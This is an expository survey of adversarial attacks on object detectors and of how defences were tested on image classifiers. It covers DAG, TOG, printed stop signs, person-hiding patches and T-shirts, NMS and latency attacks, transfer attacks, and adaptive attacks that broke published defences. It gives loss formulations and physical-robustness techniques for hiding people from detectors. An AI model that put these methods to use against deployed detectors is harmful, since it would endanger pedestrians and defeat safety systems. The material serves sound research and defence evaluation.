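# Progress of adversarial attacks and defences for object detectors

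## Object detectors, the ways they can be attacked, and what counts as progress

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds and names the objects in an image. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label (such as "person" or "stop sign") and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, drones, mobile robots and surveillance cameras use detectors to locate people, vehicles and signs, so a detector that an attacker can disable is a safety problem.

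Since 2017 researchers have published many ways to fool object detectors. Some use a garish pattern printed on cardboard or cloth, which makes the detector miss the person carrying it. Others change pixels across the whole image too slightly for a person to notice. Fewer papers propose defences. Whether attacks or defences are ahead depends heavily on how success is measured, and measuring it requires some knowledge of what a detector computes.

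### From image to boxes

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines a detector's output as a set of triples (b, c, s), where b is a box with a position, width and height, c is a class from a fixed list, and s is a score between 0 and 1. Detection is harder than image classification, which assigns one label to each image, because a detector must handle any number of objects at any size and position. Detectors usually do this by proposing far more boxes than there are objects, then deleting most of them in a clean-up step. The first version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once", a family of detectors common in this literature) lays a 7 × 7 grid over the image and predicts two boxes per cell, which gives 98 candidates even if the image contains only one object.

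Each candidate box has a position, a size, a set of class probabilities and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard filtering. The detector multiplies objectness by the class probability to get a confidence score and discards every candidate that scores below a threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeating with the next highest-scoring box that remains.

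If a detector gives a pedestrian an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.8, the confidence is their product, 0.72, and the detection passes a threshold of 0.5. An attack that lowers the objectness to 0.5 reduces the confidence to 0.40, so the detector discards the detection even though its label and box are still correct.

Training drives down a single number, the loss, which adds up three kinds of error:

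L = L_cls + L_loc + L_obj

In the account that Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give, the classification loss L_cls measures the error in the label, the localisation loss L_loc measures how far the predicted box coordinates lie from the true ones, and the objectness loss L_obj measures the error in deciding whether a box holds anything. (Some detectors have no separate objectness score. There the class confidence does the same work.)

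Detectors come in three broad designs. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions likely to contain an object, then classify and refine them. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD predict boxes and labels in a single pass. Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR in 2020, predict a fixed number of boxes, label the surplus ones "no object" and skip NMS. Some attacks therefore don't work on every design, since YOLO has no region-proposal stage to attack and DETR has no NMS step to overload.

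### How researchers score a detector

Evaluators check a predicted box against one that a human annotator drew. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and shifting one sideways by half its width lowers the IoU to one third. A prediction usually counts as correct, a "true positive", if its label matches and its IoU exceeds 0.5; otherwise it is a false positive.

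Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold admits more boxes, both correct and incorrect, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off for one class. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes computing AP by ranking all detections by confidence, recalculating precision and recall at each step down the list, plotting precision against recall, filling in the dips in the curve, and taking the area under it. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

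The "mean" in mAP usually refers to averaging over classes, but some authors use it for averaging over IoU thresholds. The PASCAL VOC benchmark fixes the IoU threshold at 0.5, while the COCO benchmark averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define AP as already averaged over classes and mAP as the average over IoU thresholds. A reported fall in "mAP" can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

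AP can also stay the same when an attack makes a deployed detector miss an object. It sums over all confidence thresholds and, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out, gives no guidance on which one to use, but a deployed detector has to use one. Suppose an attack cuts the confidence of a pedestrian's box from 0.9 to 0.3. If no false box scores above 0.3, the pedestrian still ranks ahead of every error and AP does not change. But a car that ignores every box scoring below 0.5 no longer detects the pedestrian.

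### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. The standard formulation turns training on its head. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss. The attacker holds θ fixed and looks for a change δ to the image x that raises it:

maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

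Here y is the correct answer and ε is the perturbation budget. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, so with ε = 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, no value may change by more than 8. Attacks can instead use the L2 norm, which limits the overall size of the change, or the L0 norm, which limits the number of pixels that change. In the common iterative version, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it, and repeats.

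That recipe spreads a faint change over the whole image. An adversarial patch works under a different constraint: the attacker may change pixels as much as he likes, but only inside one region. Cao and colleagues write the patched image as

x_adv = x ⊙ (1 − M) + ξ ⊙ M

where ξ is the patch, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The natural limit is now the patch's size. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how patches hold up across viewpoints, uses a default of 20% of the target object. Most patches make no attempt at invisibility.

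Digital attacks edit the image after the camera has captured it, while physical attacks put something into the scene, such as a sticker, a poster or a printed shirt. Winter and colleagues describe digital attacks as by far the more common in the literature. Digital attacks are also much easier, because a physical patch has to keep working after it is printed and as the weather, light and viewing angle change. Attackers usually address this by optimising the patch over many simulated lighting conditions and poses at once, so that it does not depend on any one of them.

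Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate model and uses it on a target that they cannot inspect. Other black-box attackers submit images to the target and learn from its outputs, and grey-box attackers know part of the design. White-box attacks are generally the strongest, but few real attackers would have access to the weights of a carmaker's detector.

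A threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, may change and wants, and a result holds only within it. Cao and colleagues, for instance, allow their attacker one surrogate detector and a set of low-resolution training photographs, then test the resulting patch on other detectors and on high-resolution driving images. Stopping their patch does not show that a defence would stop an attacker with white-box access.

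### Five ways to fail

An attacked classifier can fail in essentially one way, by returning the wrong label, so the attack success rate is simple to define. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, defines it as the percentage of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies.

There are more ways to attack a detector. An attacker can make it miss or mislabel an object, detect one that is not there, put a box in the wrong place or run more slowly. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, showed that some of these failures are closely related. Their vanishing attack follows the gradient of the objectness loss towards an output with no objects. Their fabrication attack reverses the sign of that gradient, so the detector reports many objects that are not there. Their mislabelling attack keeps the boxes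 but changes the class, for example from stop sign to umbrella.

The remaining two failures exploit the clean-up step. Among the methods that Winter and colleagues review, ShiftAttack raises the confidence of badly placed candidates until NMS keeps them and deletes the good ones. Phantom Sponges creates so many phantom boxes that NMS takes longer to run. This delay can matter even if no object disappears, because a late detection may be no use to a moving car.

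Standard scores mix these failures together. When a detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella, recall falls for stop signs and precision falls for umbrellas, and mAP combines both effects without showing which error caused them. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) found mAP and mean recall inadequate for comparing different patch attacks on detectors that use shop cameras, so it added separate rates for hiding a product and for making the detector mistake it for another.

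### One attack, several scores

Suppose a detector finds all four people in a photograph and nothing else. An attacker puts a patch on one of them, and the detector no longer finds that person. The other three boxes stay the same.

| Measure | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the targeted person | – | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Attack success over all people first detected | – | 1 of 4 (25%) |
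| Recall | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Precision | 4/4 | 3/3 |
| AP for "person" | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Depending on the metric, the attack was total, modest or, judging by precision, ineffective, and all of these figures are correct. The attacker succeeded in hiding the one person he targeted, and detecting the other three doesn't help a car avoid that person. But a reader who sees "100% attack success" in one paper and "AP fell by a quarter" in another could easily mistake the first for a much stronger attack.

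mAP can also overstate an attack's success. Cao and colleagues show images in which a patch drives mAP to nearly zero even though every person is still at least partly detected. The patch breaks one good box into several fragments, or shrinks it to cover only the upper body, so every IoU falls below 0.5 and the evaluation records only misses. They argue that a car would probably still brake for a partly detected pedestrian, so they propose a stricter measure, under which an attack succeeds only if at least one person in the image has no predicted box touching them. Their criticism is sound, but the new measure may be too strict. In a crowd, a neighbour's box can easily overlap the hidden person, and the attack would then count as a failure.

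Papers define "attack success rate" differently. For vanishing attacks, Chow and colleagues use the share of objects detected in the clean image that the detector no longer covers in the attacked one. For EBAD, an attack that relabels objects, an attacked image is a success if the chosen object gets the false label at an IoU above 0.3. ASC, which makes objects vanish by altering pixels along their outlines, uses an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies with the detector. Winter and colleagues, who collected these definitions, conclude that one cannot compare the numbers directly across papers.

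Detectors miss distant or oddly angled objects even with no attacker present, so *AdvScene* reports "attack gain", the additional failure that the patch causes. If a detector misses a bare sign in 40% of frames and a patched one in 60%, the patch accounts for 20 percentage points, but a raw success rate would attribute all 60 to it.

### What progress would mean

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that an attack claim need only be existential, while a defence claim is implicitly universal. Making one detector miss one pedestrian is enough to show that the detector is vulnerable. Proposing a defence implies that it stops every attack within the threat model, and a defence that stops nine attacks may still fail against a tenth.

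This is why the evidence for defences is harder to interpret. Support for an empirical defence comes from testing it against attacks, and the most important tests use adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack in a stated threat model. Patch defences are also easy to misjudge because some papers evaluate them by how well they locate the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) argues that this is a poor proxy for protection and scores defences on AP and attack success rate instead.

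Showing that an attack exists takes only one working example, so the claim can be true but matter little, as when a patch works only on one version of one model from one camera position. Attacks progress when they need fewer assumptions, for example when a patch that needed the target's weights works without them, or one that worked on a screen works in a street. Defences progress when they withstand a wider class of attacks without losing much speed or much accuracy on clean images. A defence that cuts the success rate of the best known attack from 90% to 30% doesn't stop every attack, but it still counts as progress because it makes the attacker's job harder.

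The number of attack and defence papers measures none of this. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among the works cited by 16 systematic reviews of AI security, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The count covers all of AI security and depends on what the reviewers chose to cite. It gives some indication of where researchers spend their effort, but not of whether a given detector is safer than its predecessor. Twenty papers may present twenty patches that all exploit the same weakness in YOLOv3, and one defence that removed that weakness would stop them all.

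## How attacks on detectors developed, 2017 to 2026

If an attack spoils the best of the many candidate boxes around a pedestrian, NMS keeps the next best one. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) say this is why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, since an attacker has to defeat all the overlapping candidates at the same time to erase an object.

### Fooling every proposal at once

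Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, built this requirement into the objective. Their Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) attacks the region proposals of two-stage detectors. For each proposal tₙ with correct class lₙ, DAG picks a wrong class l′ₙ at random and minimises

L = Σₙ [ f(lₙ; x, tₙ) − f(l′ₙ; x, tₙ) ]

where f(c; x, t) is the score that the network gives class c in proposal t of image x. Lowering L lowers the right score and raises the wrong one, summed over all the proposals. At each step DAG computes the gradient only over the proposals that the detector still labels correctly. It stops when none remain, or after 150 steps.

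Perturbing an image changes which regions the detector's first stage proposes, and the detector may label the new regions correctly. To address this, Xie and colleagues raised the overlap threshold for deleting duplicate proposals from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the perturbation, which left about 3,000 proposals per image to attack instead of about 300. Most plausible new boxes then lie within a few pixels of one that the attack has already covered.

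On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, DAG reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector from 69.14% to 5.92%. When the rows and columns of the same perturbations were shuffled, mAP was 68.68%, so the damage came almost entirely from the pattern rather than the amount of change. A version of the detector trained on more images was no more robust, with mAP falling from 72.07% to 3.36%.

DAG causes detectors to mislabel objects but is not designed to produce a particular failure. It also depends on manipulating the proposal stage, so it cannot directly attack one-stage detectors, as Chow and colleagues point out.

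### Choosing the failure

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, removed both limits. In TOG (Targeted Objectness Gradient) the attacker writes down the detections he would like the model to return, O*, and moves the image towards them in gradient steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, O*)) ]

Here α is the step size and Π projects the image back into the perturbation budget. The method needs only the detector's training loss, so it works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors.

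The hiding attack sets the target output O* to the empty set. YOLOv3's position and label loss terms apply only to candidates responsible for a real object, so an empty target leaves only the term that penalises objectness. The mislabelling attack sets the target class of each object in the clean output to either its second most likely class or its least likely one. The inventing attack changes the image to move the detector's output away from the clean output.

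The attacks ran for ten steps on PASCAL VOC images and changed no pixel value by more than about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The hiding attack cut YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43% to 0.31%, and the inventing attack cut it to 1.41%. The mislabelling attack cut it to 4.58% when targeting the second most likely label and to 1.73% when targeting the least likely. SSD512, another one-stage detector, held up slightly better against the hiding attack, which cut its mAP from 79.83% to 9.90%.

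Computing a new perturbation for each image took 0.37 seconds on one version of YOLOv3, which is slow for live video. The same team therefore trained a single universal perturbation to add to any image. Training took eight hours, and applying the perturbation took about a thousandth of a second. It was weaker than the per-image perturbations, leaving YOLOv3 at 14.16% and SSD512 at 46.17%. Chow and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but they trained a separate perturbation for each detector they attacked, so those scores depend on access to the target.

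All of these attacks are digital, and someone who wants to fool a car or a surveillance camera usually can't edit its images.

### Surviving the camera

The standard way to make a pattern survive changes of light and viewpoint, averaging over transformations (the literature calls it "expectation over transformation"), comes from work on image classifiers. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced the single image in the objective with a whole distribution T of altered versions:

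maximise E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ], averaged over transformations t drawn from T

The first term is high when the classifier gives the false label y* after a typical rotation, rescaling or change of light. The second term keeps the altered object x′ looking like the original x, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The optimiser draws new random transformations at every step. For a solid object, each transformation renders the surface pattern in a random pose, so the pattern has to fool the classifier from many sides.

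Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82%, mislabelled it as something else in 16%, and labelled it correctly in 2%. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59%. They also found that the wider the range of transformations an attack must withstand, the more the object has to be changed. This partly explains why attacks that work in the street are usually garish.

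Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied the technique to detectors in *ShapeShifter*. They averaged the classification loss over the region proposals, much as DAG does, and over random transformations, then printed the resulting stop signs. They changed only the red area and left the white letters as they were, so a person could still read the sign.

They photographed each sign indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Faster R-CNN labelled their best sign, which was designed to pass for a person, as a person in 87% of the photographs, and in 93% its top answer was not a stop sign. With only 15 photographs, a single one changes these figures by nearly seven percentage points. The drive-by test is more persuasive. They drove slowly across a car park towards the printed sign and a real one, placed side by side. The detector found the real sign in all 405 video frames and the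 printed one in a single frame. It labelled the printed sign a person in 190 frames and detected nothing there in the other 214.

However, at an angle of 60 degrees, the detector recognised all three of Chen and colleagues' strongest signs. The researchers had not simulated that distortion, and averaging over simulated distortions does not ensure that an attack will work under others.

### Hiding people

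A stop sign is flat, rigid and always the same shape. People are none of these things. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body. To cope with the variety of people, they optimised it over many photographs of pedestrians, pasting it onto each with random rotation, scale, noise and brightness. The patch minimises a sum of three terms:

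L = L_obj + α · L_nps + β · L_tv

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps is a printability penalty, which adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. L_tv, the total variation, is a smoothness penalty that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 gives a total of 3, while a row rising evenly from 0 to 1 gives 1.

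Smoothness matters because a distant camera blurs neighbouring pixels together. A fine black-and-white checkerboard reaches the detector as plain grey, so any effect that depended on the checks is lost. Wu and colleagues used the same smoothness penalty for a different reason. Shrinking a large patch to fit a small figure skips some of its pixels, so the optimiser rarely adjusts them. The penalty pushes the colours of those pixels towards those of their neighbours.

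Thys and colleagues pasted their patches digitally onto pedestrian photographs from the Inria dataset and ran YOLOv2 on them. They used YOLOv2's detections on the unpatched photographs as ground truth, so recall without a patch was 100%. A patch of random noise reduced recall to 87.14%. A patch optimised to minimise only the "person" score reduced it to 77.58%, not much better than noise, while one that minimised only objectness reduced it to 26.46%. Attacking the class score tends to make the detector classify the person as something else. One patch that attacked class and objectness together looked like a teddy bear, which is a class in YOLOv2's training data. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector trained without that class.

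They also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it worked "quite well", but gave no success rate. Wu and colleagues criticised the study for this omission.

Cardboard stays flat, and clothing doesn't. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed the earlier patch on a T-shirt, it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 only 18% of the time. They measured how cloth moves by filming a shirt with a checkerboard print and tracking the corners of the squares from frame to frame. To those points they fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for how far each point p = (φ, ψ) on the shirt shifts:

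Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ · U(‖pᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms shift, stretch and skew the whole print, and the sum bends it around the tracked points pᵢ. Xu and colleagues added these wrinkles to the transformations they averaged over, along with a learned model of how printing changes colours. Their shirt hid a person from the detector 74% of the time in digital tests. When someone wore it, it worked 57% of the time, about three times the rate of the older patch on cloth.

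The shirt also had to face the camera, because a camera at the side captures only a crumpled slice of the patch. Tiling the garment with copies doesn't solve this, since the camera may capture pieces of several copies without a complete one. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted a pattern in which every crop works by itself. They trained a neural network to generate texture of any size, then searched for the best small unit of its input to repeat. During that search they sampled crops that wrapped around from one edge of the unit to the opposite edge, so that the optimisation also covered the joins between copies.

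Hu and colleagues had T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from the cloth. Three people wore them while turning slowly in a circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The clothes hid wearers from detectors at several viewing angles, which the single-patch designs could not do reliably. Hu and colleagues had avoided 3D models of clothing because rendering software simulated fabric folds poorly. AdvCaT (2023) returned to 3D rendering and combined it with spline warping to produce a camouflage texture, according to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025).

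### Patches that pass for ordinary pictures

A person carrying a square of psychedelic noise may be invisible to the detector and very conspicuous to a guard. Naturalistic patches address this by changing what the optimiser is allowed to search. The attacker starts with a generative model G, typically a generative adversarial network (GAN), that has learned to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The attack leaves G alone and adjusts z:

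minimise over z: E[ detector's confidence in the person when the patch G(z) is on them ]

Every candidate patch is therefore an image that the generator G can produce, such as an animal or a flower, and the optimiser searches for the one that lowers the detector's confidence most. Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch, one of the attacks that Winter and colleagues review, works this way. AdvART, a later method, uses constraints in the objective to make the patch resemble a meaningful picture, and according to Winter and colleagues it outperforms the GAN-based patches.

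Making a patch look natural can, in principle, weaken the attack. G can draw only a small subset of all possible patches, so its best patch can't be stronger than the best patch overall. In practice, optimisers rarely find the best patch in either set, so the gap may be smaller than this suggests. The benefit of a natural look is also hard to score because it depends on whether people notice the patch, which AP doesn't measure.

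### Attacks on the clean-up step

Hiding a person means suppressing every candidate box around them. Attacks on NMS work in the opposite direction and help surplus boxes to survive.

Winter and colleagues describe Daedalus as shrinking the boxes until they no longer overlap. For example, two boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide, with centres 20 pixels apart horizontally, have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. At a typical threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes one of them. If both shrink to 10 pixels wide with their centres in place, they don't touch, and NMS keeps both. When this happens across the whole grid of candidates, the detector returns densely packed false detections.

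Phantom Sponges exploits the same weakness to slow the detector down. NMS finishes in one round if every box overlaps the highest-scoring one, but if no boxes overlap, it removes none of them and n boxes need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000, unless the software caps the number of candidates. The attack creates phantom boxes to push the detector towards this worst case. It uses a universal perturbation, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one for each frame. It is also designed to preserve the detections of real objects, so somebody checking the output for missing pedestrians might notice only the delay.

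### Attacking a detector out of reach

Most of the results so far come from attackers who could compute the target's gradients. Transfer attacks don't need those gradients, but early attempts did badly. Xie and colleagues computed DAG perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with one backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features. On a detector with the same backbone but more training data, mAP fell from 61.07% to 22.15%. On a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone, it fell only from 69.14% to 66.01%.

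Printed attacks transferred no better between detectors. Chen and colleagues tested photographs of their stop signs on seven other detectors, and six detected the untargeted sign in all 15 photographs. The sign designed to be detected as a person was more effective, as two detectors recognised it as a stop sign in only one or two photographs. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches, trained on YOLOv2, did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

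Wu and colleagues found otherwise. They trained patches on 10,000 COCO images, using a loss that pushes down each candidate box's score until it is safely negative. The loss then ignores that box, so training focuses on the boxes that remain. The table gives the AP for "person" when they digitally pasted each patch onto the people in test images.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
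| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |
| Trained on all three types | 13.4 | 29.8 | 24.2 |

The patch trained on YOLOv2 degraded Faster R-CNN slightly more than the patch trained on Faster R-CNN did. The Faster R-CNN patch transferred less well, especially to YOLOv3. A patch trained on three detectors together did worse than the YOLOv2 patch in every column. The grey row shows that a blank rectangle over the body accounts for more than half of the drop that the YOLOv2 patch causes on Faster R-CNN. These results are digital, and Xu and colleagues observed that transfer gets much worse once the pattern is physical.

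Even so, most later work on transfer relies on several surrogates. Xie and colleagues had already found that adding together perturbations from different networks helped: a sum from two Faster R-CNN models cut the mAP of R-FCN, a detector that neither had come from, from 78.06% to 67.25%, when each by itself had left it above 72%. The usual formulation, which Nguyen and colleagues set out, optimises one perturbation δ against a weighted sum of losses on M surrogate detectors:

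minimise over δ: Σₘ αₘ · Lₘ(x + δ), where the weights αₘ are positive and add up to 1

The weights matter a great deal because, if they are equal, a perturbation can score well by strongly fooling two easy surrogates while having no effect on a third. For their T-shirt, Xu and colleagues gave more weight to whichever detector the pattern was currently fooling least, and added a penalty to keep the weights from becoming too unequal.

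EBAD (*Ensemble-based Black-box Attacks on Dense Prediction*) also optimises how much each surrogate contributes, using queries to the target. If the target still detects the object, the attack adjusts the weights and tries again. This requires less knowledge of the target than a white-box attack, but the attacker must be able to query the detector, which is generally not possible with a parked car. CAA (*Context-Aware Transfer Attack*) combines an ensemble with information about which objects tend to appear together and where. A false label that fits the scene, such as a bus on a road, matches a pattern that detectors with quite different designs learn from ordinary photographs.

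Ensembles take a lot of compute because every step runs several detectors. T-SEA (*Transfer-based Self-Ensemble Attack*) uses a single detector and varies it slightly during training, along with the images and the patch, to approximate an ensemble. It places patches at the centre of each target object. The method is similar to averaging over transformations, except that the model also varies.

Another line of work attacks the detector's internal features rather than its outputs. UEA (*Unified and Efficient Adversary*) trains a GAN to produce perturbations that push the backbone's features towards random values, mainly in regions where the detector expects objects. Many detectors use the same few backbones, so Chow and colleagues expect the attack to transfer between detectors that share one. UEA's training still relied on DAG's objective, and therefore on region proposals. OSFD, a more recent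 attack, also distorts features, using a surrogate model. It does not target a particular type of failure, so objects may vanish, appear or change label, and the attacker has less control than with TOG.

### Transformers and vision-language detectors

Several of these assumptions hold less well for transformer detectors. These detectors do not use region proposals, many do not use NMS, and their backbones often differ from the convolutional networks on which attackers usually train. Winter and colleagues found in 2026 that modern attacks transferred poorly to transformer detectors such as DINO, but this finding concerns only transfer. AFOG, an attack from 2025, computes gradients directly on transformer detectors and iteratively learns which regions of the image to concentrate the perturbation on.

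Patch research of the same period has turned to practical obstacles: unseen detectors for Cao and colleagues, changing viewpoints for *AdvScene*.

Research on detectors with vision-language pretraining, which learn from images paired with text, is less developed. Nguyen and colleagues tested such detectors alongside conventional ones and list defence against multimodal attacks as an open problem. Some of these detectors take a written description of what to look for, which gives an attacker a second input to tamper with. The attacks described above were all designed to change only the image.

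## How image classification learned to test defences, 2018 to 2026

Researchers worked out how to test defences mainly on image classifiers, where an attack has only one goal, to make the model choose a wrong label. They score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly when someone attacks every image. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step gradient method described earlier. By 2018 several teams had reported high robust accuracy against PGD, but closer examination showed that many of their figures were too high.

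### Nine defences at one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness but had no proof of it. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hides or spoils the gradients that attacks follow without removing the underlying weakness. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly under each paper's own threat model.

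| Defence | Accuracy in its authors' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards what a generative model finds likely) | 46% | 9% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean fragments or a sample of its pixels | over 60% | 0% |

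Each defence disrupted the gradient differently. Ten-level thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually doesn't change those digits, so the gradient is zero. With random resizing, the attacker computes a gradient for one random version of the image, but the classifier then receives another. PixelDefend chains together so many network evaluations that the gradient nearly vanishes during backpropagation. Attacks only partly broke one defence, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

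The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack cut it to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combined model had been trained on examples from an attack that was too weak.

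### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues describe five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A single gradient step does better than many small ones. The longer attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture, so accuracy should drop to zero.
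- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The thermometer encoding paper's own results showed the second sign. Examples transferred from another model cut the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. But showing none of the five signs is only weak evidence that a defence works, since some defences that showed none were later broken.

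### Building an attack around a defence

An adaptive attack starts by treating the defence as part of the model. If a defence g alters the image before the classifier f receives it, perhaps using some random choice r, the attacker solves

maximise E[ L( f(gᵣ(x + δ)), y ) ] over δ, averaged over r, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Often g has no usable gradient. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. A pixel at 137 becomes 128, and so does any value up to 143, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it. An attacker with a budget of 8 can still raise the pixel to 145, which rounds to 160. The gradient doesn't reveal this weakness, even though the rounding enlarges the change in this case.

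Athalye and colleagues get round this by running the real defence forwards and a smooth substitute backwards, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Many defences leave the image looking much as it did, so g(x) ≈ x. The substitute can then be the function that changes nothing, whose derivative is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

The attacker runs the image through the defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image. The gradient is only approximate, so the attack may need more steps. This method defeated JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction, two popular ways of cleaning images.

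For a random defence, the attacker samples the randomness several times at every step and averages the gradients. The same averaging let the 3D-printed turtle fool a classifier from many angles, though there the randomness came from the camera instead of the defender. One of the nine defences switched off neurons at random and had been tested with a single gradient step. Averaging ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0%. The paper on random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible", but the attacker only needs a fresh sample at each step.

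### Adaptive tests that were too weak

These methods were public by 2018, and by 2020 nearly every new defence came with some adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below what had been claimed. They had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but it shows that an adaptive test in a paper did not guarantee that the defence was robust.

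Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools. Several teams had tested their defences with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its original evaluation approximated the reconstruction step correctly but did not average over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged across 40 random deletions per step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

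Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the largest values in each network layer to zero, which makes the loss jump at the slightest change to the image. The paper proposing it argued openly that this would stop gradient attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope of the loss from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

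Subtler failures involved the attack's loss, which should rise only when the attack gets closer to succeeding. Some teams chose a loss that could rise without any such progress. In a defence called Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a classifier picks a label, and a separate network for that label, called a detector (unrelated to object detection), accepts or rejects the input. An attacker who has made the classifier call a dog a cat has to fool only the cat detector. But the attack in the defence's own paper raised the score of whichever wrong-label detector already scored highest. If that was the frog detector, the attack used its perturbation budget without getting closer to fooling the cat detector.

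Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong label t in turn. They made the classifier predict t, then raised the score of t's detector, and kept the best result across all the labels. This attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

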